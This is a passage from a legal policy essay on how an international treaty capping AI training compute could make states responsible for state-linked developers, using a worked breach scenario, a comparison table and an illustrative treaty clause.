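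The most fundamental objection is that a treaty covering all developers has little need to identify the state-linked ones. Milanovic argues more generally that special attribution rules are usually unnecessary where a treaty already requires states to prevent wrongdoing by private actors. The International Court of Justice gave this approach some support in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the Court accepted that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors. The opinion does not establish a similar duty for AI, but it shows how one could work.

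Ownership also matters little in the practical proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed AI agreements into 34 categories, from chip registries to satellite surveillance. None of the categories depends on whether a state owns the developer. Luo (2026) proposes that states meet any duties of diligence they have by regulating the companies that supply computing power. These companies can identify customers, keep records and, in defined cases, restrict access, regardless of who owns the laboratory renting the chips.

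But a general duty assumes that the government wants to catch violators. If the developer is the government's own project, or depends on its money, inspectors may be under pressure not to look. A state can also hide a data centre more easily than a private company, because it controls the planning files and electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden facilities to become the weakest point of enforcement as the computing power needed for a violation falls. The officials who decided not to inspect properly would then hold the evidence of that failure. This conflict of interest is a better reason for identifying state-linked developers than any of the four usual arguments, and it justifies a stricter duty for them.

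### One breach under five options

Suppose a private laboratory spends US$1 billion a year. Its founders and private investors own all the shares, but the science ministry pays 40 per cent of the laboratory's budget in grants. The ministry also names two of the seven directors, and the laboratory needs its consent for any computing contract above US$100 million.

The treaty caps training at 10²⁶ operations. The laboratory trains one model for 50 days in two data centres. Each centre has 50,000 chips, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but runs at 40 per cent of capacity. Each centre performs about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the cap, but together they perform 1.7 × 10²⁶. The laboratory declares only one centre to the government's AI inspectorate. It rents the other for US$120 million with the ministry's consent, and nobody at the ministry tells the inspectorate.

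A rival government can prove that the run took place. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and each of these centres is roughly five times that size. Satellites cannot show what the chips were doing, but a former engineer has handed over the training logs. But the rival has no evidence that any official ordered the run.

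If the treaty does not define state-linked developers, the rival has to show that the laboratory's conduct was the state's. Chen and colleagues explain that a company can be a state organ in fact only if it depends completely on the state. State funding for 40 per cent of the laboratory's budget does not establish that dependence. The laboratory also exercises no governmental power, and funding is not enough under Article 8. The rival's best evidence is the ministry's consent to the rental contract, which shows that the ministry could have stopped the run. But effective control requires control over the operation from beginning to end, and the ministry did not decide what the laboratory did with the chips. The state is therefore probably not responsible.

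A training run that was not the state's act at the time could become one afterwards. Under Article 11 of the ILC Articles, conduct becomes the state's if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own, which Chen and colleagues take to require a clear statement at the highest level of government. An announcement by the president that the nation had trained the model and took responsibility for doing so would qualify. Praise for the laboratory, or quiet use of the model, would not be enough.

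Suppose the treaty also puts a government in breach whenever a developer defined as linked to it exceeds the cap, whatever the government did to prevent it. An ownership threshold would not cover the laboratory, because the ministry has no shares in it. If the ministry had received 40 per cent of the shares in return for its money, a majority test would still not cover the laboratory. The presumption in the United States–Singapore agreement would cover it if the ministry's block was the largest, unless the government rebutted the presumption.

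If the treaty lists state-linked developers and the laboratory is on the list, the rival state has to prove only that the training run exceeded the cap. If the laboratory is not on the list because its founders set it up after the signing, or because the government traded its listing for a concession, the state is not responsible.

Under a control test, the rival must prove the funding, the board seats and the consent right, so it needs to obtain the grant agreement. With USTR's wording, the government would have a reasonable defence. It appoints only two of the seven directors, its right of consent does not let it initiate anything, and it would compare its grant conditions to loan covenants, which do not confer control by themselves. If the test counted the power to prevent a training run as a factor, the rival would probably win.

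Under a general duty of diligence, the rival has to show that the run took place within the state's jurisdiction and that the government failed to take reasonable care, but it doesn't have to prove any link. One part of the government approved a contract that another part needed to know about. That is a serious failure, and the state would probably be responsible for it because both parts belong to the state.

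| Option | What the rival must prove, besides the run | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Instructions, direction or control over the run, or later adoption | Probably not |
| Ownership threshold | A majority shareholding | No |
| Named list | The laboratory's name on the list | Only if listed |
| Control test | Power over important decisions | Open to dispute; depends on the factors |
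| General duty of diligence | A failure to take reasonable care | Probably yes |
| General duty, stricter for state-linked developers | Either the link or the failure | Probably yes |

The general duty does well in this case because the government was careless and left a paper trail. If the laboratory had hidden the second contract from everyone, a diligent government would not have been in breach, and only a list or a control test could have made it responsible. The combination in the last row deals with both situations. It also makes mistakes in the definition matter less, because the duty of diligence still covers developers that the definition misses.

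### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's own illustration of that combination. No government or organisation has proposed it, and the figures are placeholders.

> 1. A *covered developer* is any person or body that uses, or plans to use, more than 10²⁵ operations to train one model, counting all operations since training began, whoever supplied them. Legal form, purpose and profit are irrelevant.
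>
> 2. A covered developer is *linked* to a Party if the Party, directly or through others, (a) holds more than 20 per cent of the votes and the largest block; (b) supplied more than 25 per cent of its funds or computing power in any of the past three years; or (c) can order or prevent its training runs. Points (a) and (b) do not apply if the Party proves that it lacks the power in (c). Laws that apply equally to all developers do not create that power.
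>
> 3. Each Party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent, detect and stop training beyond 10²⁶ operations by any developer on its territory or established under its law. Each Party shall ensure that developers linked to it never exceed that limit, wherever they train. No Party shall order, encourage or assist anyone to exceed it.
>
> 4. Each Party shall report to the Secretariat every covered developer on its territory or established under its law, and any other covered developer linked to it. The report shall list the votes, special rights, appointments, funds and computing power that the Party holds or supplies. Each Party shall report whether or not it accepts that a link exists, and shall answer reasoned questions within ten days. A panel may draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal. Sensitive records may go to the Secretariat alone.
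>
> 5. The Secretariat may lower the figures in paragraphs 1 and 3 for training runs that start after the change. The change lapses after 90 days unless a majority of the Parties approves it. Raising a figure requires the approval of two-thirds of the Parties.
>
> 6. This Article does not exclude or limit the general rules of international law on the attribution of conduct to a state.

Under this definition, coverage depends on computing power, and the link to the state affects only how strict the duty is. The voting test follows the United States–Singapore agreement. The funding test covers grants, which a test based on shares would miss. The definition includes the power to "prevent" a run because USTR's wording leaves out vetoes. The grants alone would link the invented laboratory to its government. The government could not rebut the presumption, because it could have blocked the second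 computing contract.

The best objection is that almost any large funder can prevent a training run by threatening to stop paying, so the right to rebut may be of little use. A government that pays for safety research at a large laboratory could become answerable for everything the laboratory trains, and might stop paying as a result. The drafters could reply that a funder that large can insist on access to the training records. They could also raise the 25 per cent figure, though each increase would make it easier for a government to support a laboratory without answering for it.

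**The duty to ensure.** Paragraph 3 gives states a duty of diligence for all developers and a duty of result for state-linked ones. It covers developers on a state's territory and those established under its law, so two governments would normally be responsible for supervising a company that rents chips abroad. The duty has to fall on governments because most companies have no comparable duty in international law. Human rights law, for example, does not oblige private developers to take precautions against existential threats from AI (*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

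The difference in strictness gives governments a reason to move sensitive work to private companies that they don't visibly support. The ban on ordering or encouraging a forbidden run is meant to counter this, but a complaining state would again have to prove that the government had ordered or encouraged the run. A duty of result for every developer would remove the incentive, but governments would be less likely to accept it because they would be in breach whenever a company hid a forbidden run from them.

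Governments would have to disclose every covered developer, so none could refuse to answer questions about a developer by denying its link to the state. If a government still refused, the treaty would allow an adverse inference, as the trade annexes do. A government that distrusted the Secretariat's staff might leave out a secret laboratory even if reports were confidential. The omission would itself be a breach, and easier to prove than a government order to the developer, but only after somebody had found the laboratory.

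*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that governments can easily update. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act allows changes to its computing threshold but has no automatic formula for them.

Experts disagree on which way a threshold should move. The same paper notes a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ operations, since the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a level that DeepSeek's R1 model had already exceeded about fourfold. The European threshold identifies models that need closer regulation, so it can rise as large models become common. The threshold for a ban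 meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The illustrative clause therefore makes lowering the figures easier than raising them.

The temporary change is adapted from a draft treaty. *If Anyone Builds It* would let the head of the agency alter thresholds immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the agency's council approved a longer period. Scher and colleagues would give control to a small council, starting with the United States and China, because fewer governments can act faster. Any such procedure could let officials change a state's obligations before its parliament had discussed them, but ninety days gives governments some time to object. Limiting the change to new runs protects developers that have already started, but it would reward a developer that heard about the change and started early.

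Paragraph 6, the savings clause, prevents the argument that succeeded in *UPS* and *Mesa Power*. Paragraph 3 already forbids a government to order a run, but paragraph 6 may affect what a claimant has to prove. If the run is the state's own act, the state has to make good the harm the run caused. If the state only failed to prevent the run, the claimant may also have to show that proper supervision would have stopped it. The clause would also keep the state responsible for acts that paragraph 3 does not mention, such as a false report that a laboratory submits to the Secretariat on a ministry's instructions.

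A stronger objection is that the clause preserves the uncertainty that a definition was supposed to remove. A government could comply with the first five paragraphs and still face a claim under Article 8, where the parties would again dispute how much control is enough. Negotiators could limit that uncertainty by stating in the treaty that funding and votes alone do not attribute a developer's conduct to the state under the general rules. That would mostly restate existing law, and it would reassure governments that paragraph 2 was not an indirect means of attribution.
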